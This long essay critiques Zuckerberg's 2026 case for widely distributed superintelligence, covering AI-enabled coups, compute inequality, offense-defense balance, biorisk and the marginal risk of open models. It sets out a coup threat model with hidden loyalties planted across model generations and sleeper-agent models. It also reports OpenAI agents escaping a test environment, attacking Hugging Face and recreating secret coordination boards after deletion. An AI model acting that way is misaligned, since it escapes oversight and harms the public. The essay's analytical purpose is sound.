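Three years later, Zuckerberg expected people to have superintelligence within a few years. In an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, he starts from the fact that people disagree about what is good. Any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so he thinks it could never be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its developers built it. He concludes that safety has to come from competing interests that check each other, as it does in democratic government.

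He illustrates this with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. He expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument about cyber security and business. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had the same ability, they would use it to repair their systems. A single business with superintelligence would crush its competitors, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic.

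Zuckerberg applies the idea to AI systems too. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have different agents, each aligned with its owner's goals. These agents would compete with and restrain one another. Several leading laboratories whose models had different values would add another check. He wants the government to receive unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers from the laboratories, so that it can secure critical systems without delaying public access. In the long run he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

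These examples compare a single holder with complete equality and leave out everything in between, such as a world where everyone has one good AI lawyer and a few companies have ten thousand. The courtroom is also an unusually favourable setting. Two equally good lawyers restrain each other because a judge decides between them and the state enforces the ruling. A citizen facing an army may have no judge whom the army obeys, in which case equally good advice would help the citizen much less.

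### How a small group could seize power with AI

Zuckerberg says little about how someone with exclusive access to AI would take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe such a takeover in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they say the systems of April 2025 were far from this.

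"AI-Enabled Coups" begins with the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer face that risk. The paper calls this kind of obedience singular loyalty, and its greatest concern is singular loyalty in the armed forces.

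The loyalty could also be secret. A company's chief executive might order its research AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next model. That model would build the same allegiance into its successor, and an army might eventually buy robots that run on a descendant. Researchers have already made "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. This makes hidden loyalties more than speculation, but it falls far short of showing that an allegiance could survive several generations of models and military testing.

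The third danger, exclusive access, is closest to what Zuckerberg fears. It could develop in stages:

- Rising costs or a government takeover leave only one or a few leading developers.
- One of them automates AI research and pulls ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of full automation would bring as much progress from software alone as three years did at recent rates.
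- Its executives replace human researchers with AI systems, so very few people can use the best models or even know how good they are.
- The group uses these models to design autonomous weapons, without employees who might expose the plan, or to hack robots that the army already has.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening. They could also take power more gradually, using AI for propaganda, political strategy and finding weak points in the constitution.

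This depends on a chain of conditions, and there is some evidence against it. Davidson and colleagues note that in a dataset of the most expensive models, the number of groups training them rose from four in 2000–2020 to more than twenty after 2020, but they still expect concentration in the end.

They agree with Zuckerberg that sharing access makes a coup harder, but they would not share everything with everyone. They would usually share strategic abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and keep military research restricted but overseen by several government bodies. Their firmest rule is that no single actor should have sole control of a dangerous ability. Giving auditors, opposition parties and rival agencies hosted access can satisfy that rule. The danger of a coup is therefore a strong reason to avoid a monopoly, but a much weaker reason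 to publish every model's weights.

To reach Zuckerberg's conclusion from there, one has to show that broad distribution would restrain the powerful without causing intolerable harm. That requires four premises: access gives people real power, the AI capabilities they hold are equal enough to matter, rivals check one another, and society can survive the misuse.

### Does access give people real power?

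Access gives people less power when someone else can take it away. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agrees with the case against centralised AI and has made it himself for years, but he thinks Zuckerberg is the last person to trust with it. He blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for turning an open web into closed platforms, and recalls that Facebook sued a service that accessed the site on its users' behalf. A personal agent would have to do much the same whenever its owner's interests differed from a platform's. Masnick also notes that Zuckerberg started raising the dangers of concentrated power at about the time Meta fell behind in AI. Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), is just as suspicious of everyone else, and thinks self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

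Open weights solve only part of this problem, because having a copy of today's model gives people no say over the next one. The blogger Vivian Voss describes a 2024 Nature paper that found companies often use the language of openness in ways that concentrate power, since hardly anyone else can train such a model from scratch.

Zuckerberg's example of a community that benefits from AI is Richland Parish in Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data centre and teachers received $50,000 bonuses from the extra tax revenue. Platformer points out that officials unveiled the project after dozens of non-disclosure agreements and no public meetings. Even with excellent AI assistants, residents could still have learned of the deal too late to influence it.

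A deeper problem, raised by Davidson and colleagues' discussion of dictators, is that ordinary people's power over rulers has depended partly on rulers needing their work and obedience. A personal agent may make a clerk or a soldier more capable, but if AI can replace them, the ruler still won't need them. Zuckerberg would reply that people will invent new things and new jobs. That might preserve their incomes, but a general with robot soldiers still wouldn't need their consent.

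Access does give people power against institutions that still answer to courts or voters. A journalist could search through a huge release of government documents, and a tenant could contest an unlawful eviction without paying a lawyer.

### The same weights, unequal computers

Two people can have identical copies of a model and get very different results. Someone with more computing power can run more copies and let each one work for longer. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for its o1 model, whose score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% as it used more computing power to answer.

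Estimates for 2030 show how large the gap could become. The research group Epoch expects the largest AI company to have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if the company uses 40% of that capacity, the total is roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level AI workers day and night.

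The brain estimates are extremely uncertain, but they cancel out when we compare two owners of the same model. A person with one such chip would have a hundred-millionth of the company's capacity, and most people wouldn't have even one. Publishing the weights would not change this ratio.

How much the ratio matters depends on the task. For some tasks, extra copies of an AI soon stop helping. Once an AI lawyer has found the law that makes an eviction illegal, a thousand more copies add almost nothing. In a contest, where people need to do better than an opponent, extra copies keep helping. A company with a million agents can search for flaws in a small firm's software much more thoroughly than the firm can with one. In Zuckerberg's courtroom, extra copies would soon stop helping with a simple dispute, but a large commercial case is more like a contest because there are millions of documents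 to search and every possible argument to prepare for.

Zuckerberg's plan for distributing compute would probably preserve much of the inequality. Meta would offer everyone a free version and sell additional compute through an auction, which he says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But what people are willing to bid depends on how much money they have, so a bank can outbid a tenants' association even if the association needs the compute more.

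Howard worried about a future in which "an elite few" own the compute. He suggested that volunteers could pool the graphics processors in gamers' computers to train open models, as others had pooled home computers for scientific projects. In 2023, gamers' processors had more total capacity than the ones used for AI. He admitted that organising this would be difficult. The pooled machines would also have to exchange data over home internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

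Developers also use new models internally months before releasing them, which adds to the inequality. According to Davidson and colleagues, the cost of training a frontier model grows 2.5 times each year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three. Less wealthy groups can therefore often match a frontier model one or two years later, but by then the leaders have something better. This lag may be harmless while progress is steady, but it would be very serious if three years of progress could happen in four months.

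Parts of Zuckerberg's argument require unequal compute. He writes that defenders, by whom he mainly means the police and the armed forces, will have more compute, can get more intelligence from the same models, and will sometimes have better models. He says society must ensure that they always have more power than the people they guard against. He also wants a balance of power that favours individuals, partly to prevent government tyranny. Both goals can be met if the state is stronger than any criminal gang but weaker than the public as a whole. Democracies try to arrange this with elections, courts and soldiers who may refuse unlawful orders, so protection from the defenders would have to come more from these institutions than from everyone's personal agents.

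He also acknowledges that inequality could be more extreme if an AI system improved itself and learned to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. With a fraction of the world's compute, that system could have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined and become, in his words, "the singular superintelligence we fear". If the gain were 100-fold, 1% of the world's compute would be enough.

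Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much compute that they can use enough of it for self-improvement to keep up and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals. A majority of the hardware may not be enough. Suppose 80% of the compute serves people at today's efficiency, and 20% belongs to a self-improving system that uses it 100 times as efficiently. The system would have 25 times as much effective intelligence as all the people together. They would keep up only if they received its improvements almost immediately. Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months, but he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable".

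### Would rivals check one another?

Competition could make a secret takeover harder. When several developers have similar abilities, a government can buy from more than one of them and use one company's models to monitor another's. Davidson and colleagues give this as a reason not to merge AI development into a single national project, where a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect every system the state uses. This argument supports having several strong developers, even if none of them publishes any weights.

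But holders of a powerful technology who restrain one another don't necessarily protect anyone else. Orwell expected his equally matched super-states to leave each other alone and keep dominating everyone beneath them. Large AI companies could similarly compete for customers while lobbying together against rules that would limit them all. Whether ordinary users could hold one another in check depends on how many there are, how attack compares with defence, and compute.

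Zuckerberg also hopes that rival AI agents will check each other. Some evidence from the summer of 2026 is discouraging. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Platformer reports that the agents had used secret message boards to coordinate, and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. This shows that a large number of agents won't necessarily check each other, though these were one company's agents in one test, so it doesn't prove that agents with different owners would collude. The columnist's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the power, when developers can't yet reliably control the systems they want to hand out.

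Zuckerberg replies that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This is the weakest step in his essay. Users will notice if an agent books the wrong flight, but an agent with a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would book flights correctly for years without revealing it, and widespread trust would make the problem worse.

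Scott Alexander writes at Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't think the big companies have AI under control, but that if they did, open-weight models would pose only a limited threat of takeover. If that is because the companies would have much stronger systems, the same advantage would limit how far open models could restrain the companies.

### Misuse, and what Zuckerberg says about biology

Everyone in this dispute accepts that some people will misuse widely available AI. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the American cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that open AI will empower criminals as well as dissidents, but that concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". Howard relies on a similar judgement when he says that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. Both judgements are reasonable if one criminal can do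 only limited damage, but much less reassuring if a single group could start an epidemic.

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than software, and says it calls for extra humility because there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage, perhaps because cyberattacks make more money. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models. He also wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful cases appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". He thinks the long-term answer is faster scientific progress.

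David Wroe's claim that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his balance of power is only partly accurate. Zuckerberg never states an exemption, and he says the general pattern of stronger defenders applies to bioterrorism as well as hacking. But in practice he does treat biology differently. He claims that giving everyone a superintelligence for cyber security would make everyone safe, but he never claims this for a biological one. For biology, he relies on controlling materials and making the models less dangerous, which means withholding some abilities from the public.

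Zuckerberg's promise to adjust is reasonable for harms that start small, such as a new kind of fraud. Platformer objects that he never explains what would happen with a harm people can't learn from gradually, such as an engineered pandemic. Open weights make this problem worse, because a change of strategy would affect only later models. His controls on materials are probably the strongest part of his answer, because they would still work against people who already had the weights.

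### The case for accepting some concentration

If misuse could be catastrophic, a monopoly might be the lesser evil. A contributor to the forum LessWrong explores this in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, but says he hasn't settled the question. He uses "offence-dominant" to describe weapons that people can't defend against, or can defend against only at absurd cost. He expects advanced AI to make some of these weapons cheap to build, and the cost of training such AI to fall quickly.

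He argues that deterrence would not solve this, because it breaks down as the number of armed actors grows. Defence would be too expensive, since defenders have to prepare for every threat and attackers need only one gap. For example, someone could release two pandemics at once for much less than a country would have to spend to prepare for both. He claims that spending on defence would have to grow exponentially as threats multiply, though he doesn't derive this. He concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China together, would have to get the most powerful AI first and stop everyone else from building it. The public could still use AI for things like medical research once the authority had blocked the dangerous uses.

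He thinks most people might live well under such a monopoly. AI could make goods so plentiful that a comfortable life for everyone would cost the rulers a tiny part of their wealth, so only a few rulers would need to care about other people. Those who didn't care couldn't get rid of those who did, because each would have weapons capable of terrible retaliation. He compares this to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter the much stronger United States from imposing its will.

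A reply under the post rejects nearly all of this. Its writer argues that people also like having power over others, often more than they like being generous, and that, judging by history, the powerless probably wouldn't be allowed to leave. In his view, ordinary people gained political influence when guns let a peasant kill a knight, because the powerful then had a reason to fear them. He says being economically useful wasn't enough, since slaves were useful too. He therefore favors cheap offensive weapons, and thinks North Korea proves his point because the regime can threaten foreigners, but its own citizens have nothing to threaten the regime with.

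The reply is persuasive about the danger of relying on rulers' kindness, but less persuasive about the weapons. Muskets gave power to large groups because a thousand rebels with muskets were far stronger than one, so a rebellion needed a lot of support. A pathogen that ten people could release would let those ten people make threats whether or not anyone supported them. It would give power to whoever was most willing to use it, rather than to the public. Orwell's remark about barbarism fits such a pathogen better than his praise of the rifle does.

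Trying to establish a monopoly would also be dangerous. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that if a state openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence, it would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres. The LessWrong proposal avoids some of that danger by having the United States and China cooperate, but other countries would have to accept permanent subordination to both.

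Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single centralised project could reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and protect its weights better. They would still avoid one unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. In that case, they would have legislatures, courts and ideally allied governments oversee it, and let several companies sell access to its models. Fewer people would then have the most dangerous abilities than Zuckerberg wants, but those people would have reasons to watch each other.

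Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the choice between concentrating superintelligence and distributing it. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause advanced AI development and favour controllable tools. Under a pause, no one would have to decide who gets a superintelligence, but governments would have to stop every serious developer, including those in rival countries.

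## Whether many users would hold one another in check

Zuckerberg expects people with competing interests to "naturally check and balance each other", as quoted in Platformer. American gun-rights advocates similarly say it takes "a good guy with a gun" to stop a bad one. The AI version of this argument is that well-meaning people far outnumber criminals and terrorists, so if everyone has the same powerful model, the majority will use it to stop the few. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls supporters of this view the "good guy with an AI" people.

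The argument is most convincing for software. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more graphics processors. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before release. He thinks AI may help defenders more, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

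Defenders have already needed an open model at least once. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders, but one case doesn't show who would usually win if attackers and defenders had the same model.

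David Wroe replies in Open Forum that a stable balance among 8.3 billion armed players is "far from assured". Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for mainly two players. He thinks that even if a balance emerged, the world might first go through "carnage" in cyber security and elsewhere. There were signs of this in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

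A weakness in Wroe's comparison with the Cold War is that programmers can defend software by repairing its flaws, while the superpowers relied on the threat of retaliation because neither could block a large missile attack. The gun slogan doesn't fit software very well either, because an AI that repairs software is more like a bulletproof vest than a gun. How much protection people can get from the same technology therefore matters more than whether most of them are good.

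### How small risks add up

A tiny risk from each person can become a large risk when enough people have the same capability. Suppose that N people hold it, that each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. The chance that one particular holder causes no catastrophe is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

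1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder has a one in 10 million chance of doing something terrible in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one will is about 0.01% with 1,000 holders and about 63% with 10 million. Each person in the larger group is still extremely unlikely to do anything terrible, but the group is large enough that an average of one per year will.

The formula also applies to a few powerful holders. If five companies or governments each have a 1% chance per year of abusing their control, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 4.9%.

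| Holders | Yearly chance for each | At least one in a year | At least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 500,000 people | 1 in 10 million | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10 million people | 1 in 10 million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5 companies or governments | 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 63% |

These numbers are invented, and other guesses would reverse the comparison. If p were one in 10 billion, 10 million people would produce a yearly risk of 0.1%, far less than the 4.9% from the five powerful holders. The risk from the powerful holders also accumulates, so a 4.9% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over 20 years.

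The formula also assumes that holders act independently, which is unrealistic. One well-publicised attack could inspire others, or it could frighten governments into preventing them. Five powerful holders might watch each other closely, which would lower the risk, or they might work together.

The harms differ in kind as well. An engineered epidemic could kill millions and then end, while a group that seized a state might kill fewer but rule for decades and eliminate every way of removing it. Someone could accept all the numbers in the table and still prefer either arrangement, depending on which outcome they think is worse.

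Supporters of the "good guy with an AI" argument would say that p isn't fixed, because everyone else's defences would stop most attacks. Under the formula, defenders would have to stop about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed for 10 million people with the capability to be no more dangerous than the five powerful holders. If all 8.3 billion people had it, there would be about 830 such attacks a year, and defenders would have to stop roughly 99.99% of them.

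### When more investment helps the defender

Defenders can stop nearly every attack more easily when they have only a few places to protect, when one repair works for everyone, and when people install it before attackers strike.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and attacks on software. In these models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

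Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country building a wall along its border. If it can afford only half the wall, an invader will go through the gap. If it spends twice as much and finishes the wall, it gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, didn't cover the frontier with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited that gap in the Second World War. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

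In their software model, a program contains a fixed number of flaws, V. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of useful flaws is:

A × (1 − D/V)

Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, but eventually the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

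Better AI tools increase A and D together, so in the model a dangerous period comes first and a safer one follows. Nobody knows how long the dangerous period would last. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively only if defenders found most flaws faster than programmers introduced them.

Giving attackers and defenders the same model could also help defenders. Two copies of a model may find the same flaws, whereas two people searching by hand tend to notice different ones, so the defender could repair the flaws that the attacker was about to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defender, which is a good reason to ensure that defenders have any model that attackers have.

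In the model, all defenders act as one, and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as that defender finds it. But a software company can publish a repair that thousands of hospitals and small businesses fail to install, and the repair may show attackers where to look. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the encouraging result depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers gain an advantage however good the available tools are.

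More investment by both sides doesn't always end up helping the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe say it will if the attacker can exploit gaps in the defense at first, but the defender can make each point safe, can eventually cover every point, and would then be safe overall. A warship under missile attack probably can't cover every point, because its own missiles would interfere with one another. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, ten against ten lets two through on average and a hundred against a hundred lets twenty through, so adding missiles on both sides increases the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, so we can't tell from their paper whether biology is more like the software or the warship.

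### Identifying and deterring attackers

Defenders don't have to block every attack if they can frighten attackers out of trying. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker (known as attribution) and the attacker has something to lose. Both conditions held for the Cold War superpowers, since each would probably have known who had launched a large missile attack and each had cities the other could destroy. But someone who runs a downloaded model in another country may expect never to get caught.

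Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Jon Lindsay's suggestion that as cyberattacks get larger, launching them anonymously may become harder relative to identifying the attacker. If so, deterrence might work against the largest attacks even if it failed against thousands of small ones. This would help against a state or a ransomware gang that wants to keep its money, but not much against people who don't mind dying or going to prison.

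Hosted access makes it easier to trace misuse to particular users. CBS News reports that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees a closed system. The company banned the accounts and reported them. If the same people had used downloaded weights, the police would have needed another way to find out.

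### Bostrom's easy nukes

Some weapons might be so destructive that neither defence nor deterrence would be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing related research without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if they all kept quiet, other scientists would eventually discover it.

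A government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but both are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse completely.

He doesn't claim that such a technology exists. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

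The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small number of people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. He doubts that changing some of their minds would help much. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person may be enough and thousands would remain.

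A weapon can be this dangerous even if it is hard to make. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make one. Most cities would probably survive if the result were a single small, bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions of people after one release. An AI model could therefore be dangerous if it enabled a few determined teams to make such a disease, even if it didn't turn every user into a bioweapons expert.

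He thinks about powerful holders differently. If only one in a million actors would ever launch a nuclear first strike, a handful of states having nuclear weapons wouldn't be very alarming. It becomes alarming when ordinary leaders have a strong incentive to strike, for instance because they fear that a rival will strike first. The 1% chance in the table could therefore be much higher when companies or governments are in a desperate race than when they are at peace.

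Bostrom's answer to easy nukes is extremely effective "preventive policing". In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when someone does something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its annual income. This is a problem for people who support wide access because they fear concentrated power, since giving everyone a capability as dangerous as easy nukes would create a strong reason to give the police almost unlimited power.

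In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Nick Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking for new dangers. Bostrom says he leaves the dangers out because people already understand them well. Hanson disagrees, and warns that extreme cases can lead to bad rules. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause.

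Hanson also hasn't seen any data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend of this kind and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence against assuming that every new technology makes lone attackers more dangerous, but it is less reassuring about AI, because AI agents might do much of the work that used to require a team.

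In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis": such a devastating capability is extremely unlikely to appear, even if governments remain as limited as they are now. He thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risks come down to which of these worlds people believe they live in.

He doesn't think intuition can answer the question. The American admiral William Leahy knew a great deal about explosives, yet he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The answer may also depend on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

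### Why software and biology may differ

A software fix can be copied almost as easily as the program itself, so a company that has fixed a flaw can send the fix to a billion devices. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers. He argues that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and that programmers can change the code once they know about the flaws. An army, by contrast, wouldn't publish a map of its landmines, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

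Biological defence is much slower. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task" even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. The first of those vaccines were ready within a year, faster than his phrase suggests, but producing and delivering enough for the world took much longer.

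The design of a vaccine is as easy to copy as a software repair, but factories have to make every dose, and someone has to deliver it to a person who is willing to take it. Defenders also can't test the human body for every weakness and rewrite it before an attack, as programmers can with their own code. They may not know which disease to prepare for until people are ill. So it's hard to see how they could close all the gaps, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model requires.

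Better AI may not solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Defenders also can't always rely on having the stronger model. If progress in a field approaches a ceiling, everyone's models become about equally good, and the outcome depends on whether the technology makes attack or defence easier.

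The evidence about biology is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Amodei also says only "may", and wants developers to answer the question by testing models before release. A few general defences, such as filtering the air in buildings, could help against many airborne diseases without anyone identifying them first. But people may not pay for enough of them. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little of this kind of safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy it. Even if millions of people each had an excellent AI model, they might still not build a system that detects new diseases early.

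### Other barriers to catastrophe

People who are less worried than Amodei often reply that almost nobody wants to kill strangers, which is true but already accounted for in the formula. The reply works only if almost none of the dangerous people can succeed, so something other than good intentions has to stop them.

Physical obstacles might hold users in check. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, described a crude bomb that would need only explosives, a few things from a hardware shop and about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide powder. The design was simple enough for another physicist to carry out. Ordinary people still can't build one because plutonium is hard to get. Biology has fewer such obstacles if Amodei is right that the materials are widely available, but governments could create some. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff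 in certain laboratories, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting customers buy their own synthesis machines.

Attackers also make mistakes, and police catch some of them. Alexander points out that anthrax, ricin and botulinum, the agents that bioterrorists have traditionally used, don't scale up to mass killing. Investigators discovered one suspected laboratory, in Las Vegas, before anyone had released anything. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his example, someone mails anthrax and kills two people instead of one, and the government panics and bans everything. He worries that a smaller attack might never come first as a warning, but he thinks AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier.

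Saxe writes that criminals have had wide access for a few years to AI that can help them trick people into giving away passwords, but it hasn't completely transformed their operations. He finds this somewhat encouraging. It suggests that criminals can be slow to adopt new tools, but we can infer little from it about a weapon that only one group would have to use once.

Most of these barriers would work whether or not the public had powerful AI, because they depend mainly on governments and companies. An ordinary person's AI agent can repair their laptop, but it can't screen a stranger's DNA order or search a suspect's garage.

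## Who gains when a model is released and who is delayed when it is withheld

When a developer withholds a model, some people will still get a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model, and some can get one much sooner than others. A ransomware gang that already has an equally good model loses nothing, while a hospital's two-person security team may lose the only good tool it could have had.

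### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing open-weight models based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. For example, releasing an open model that gives accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics adds little risk if anyone can find the same information on the internet.

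Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. Analysts identify the threat and who is behind it, estimate how much of the harm already happens, and list existing defences. They then look for evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily society could defend against the added harm, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase it.

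Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, people without any expertise could use it. The rating for software flaws is now out of date, because models have become much better at finding them since early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for this.

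The drawback of comparing each model with earlier ones is that the baseline keeps rising. If each release raises the yearly risk by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small additions could build up like this until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises against comparing new models only with existing ones, especially since nobody can withdraw open models. A second, fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do without any AI, would show the whole increase. Better defences could keep the risk from rising.

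Most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

### Who would get the knowledge anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, lists factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, these include whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

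Who gains from a release depends on what is published. A paper describing a new method mainly helps people skilled enough to build it, whereas almost anyone can run some finished attack programs. Model weights are especially useful to people who can run a model but couldn't afford to train one.

Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already have the knowledge, can understand it, and can turn it into a fix that people adopt. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Building owners could learn about the weakness as easily as burglars, but the only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will damage security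 more often than publishing software flaws does.

In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the largest version of its language model GPT-2, two master's students rebuilt and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that publishing adds little marginal risk because someone else will publish soon, and should ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation causes the releases.

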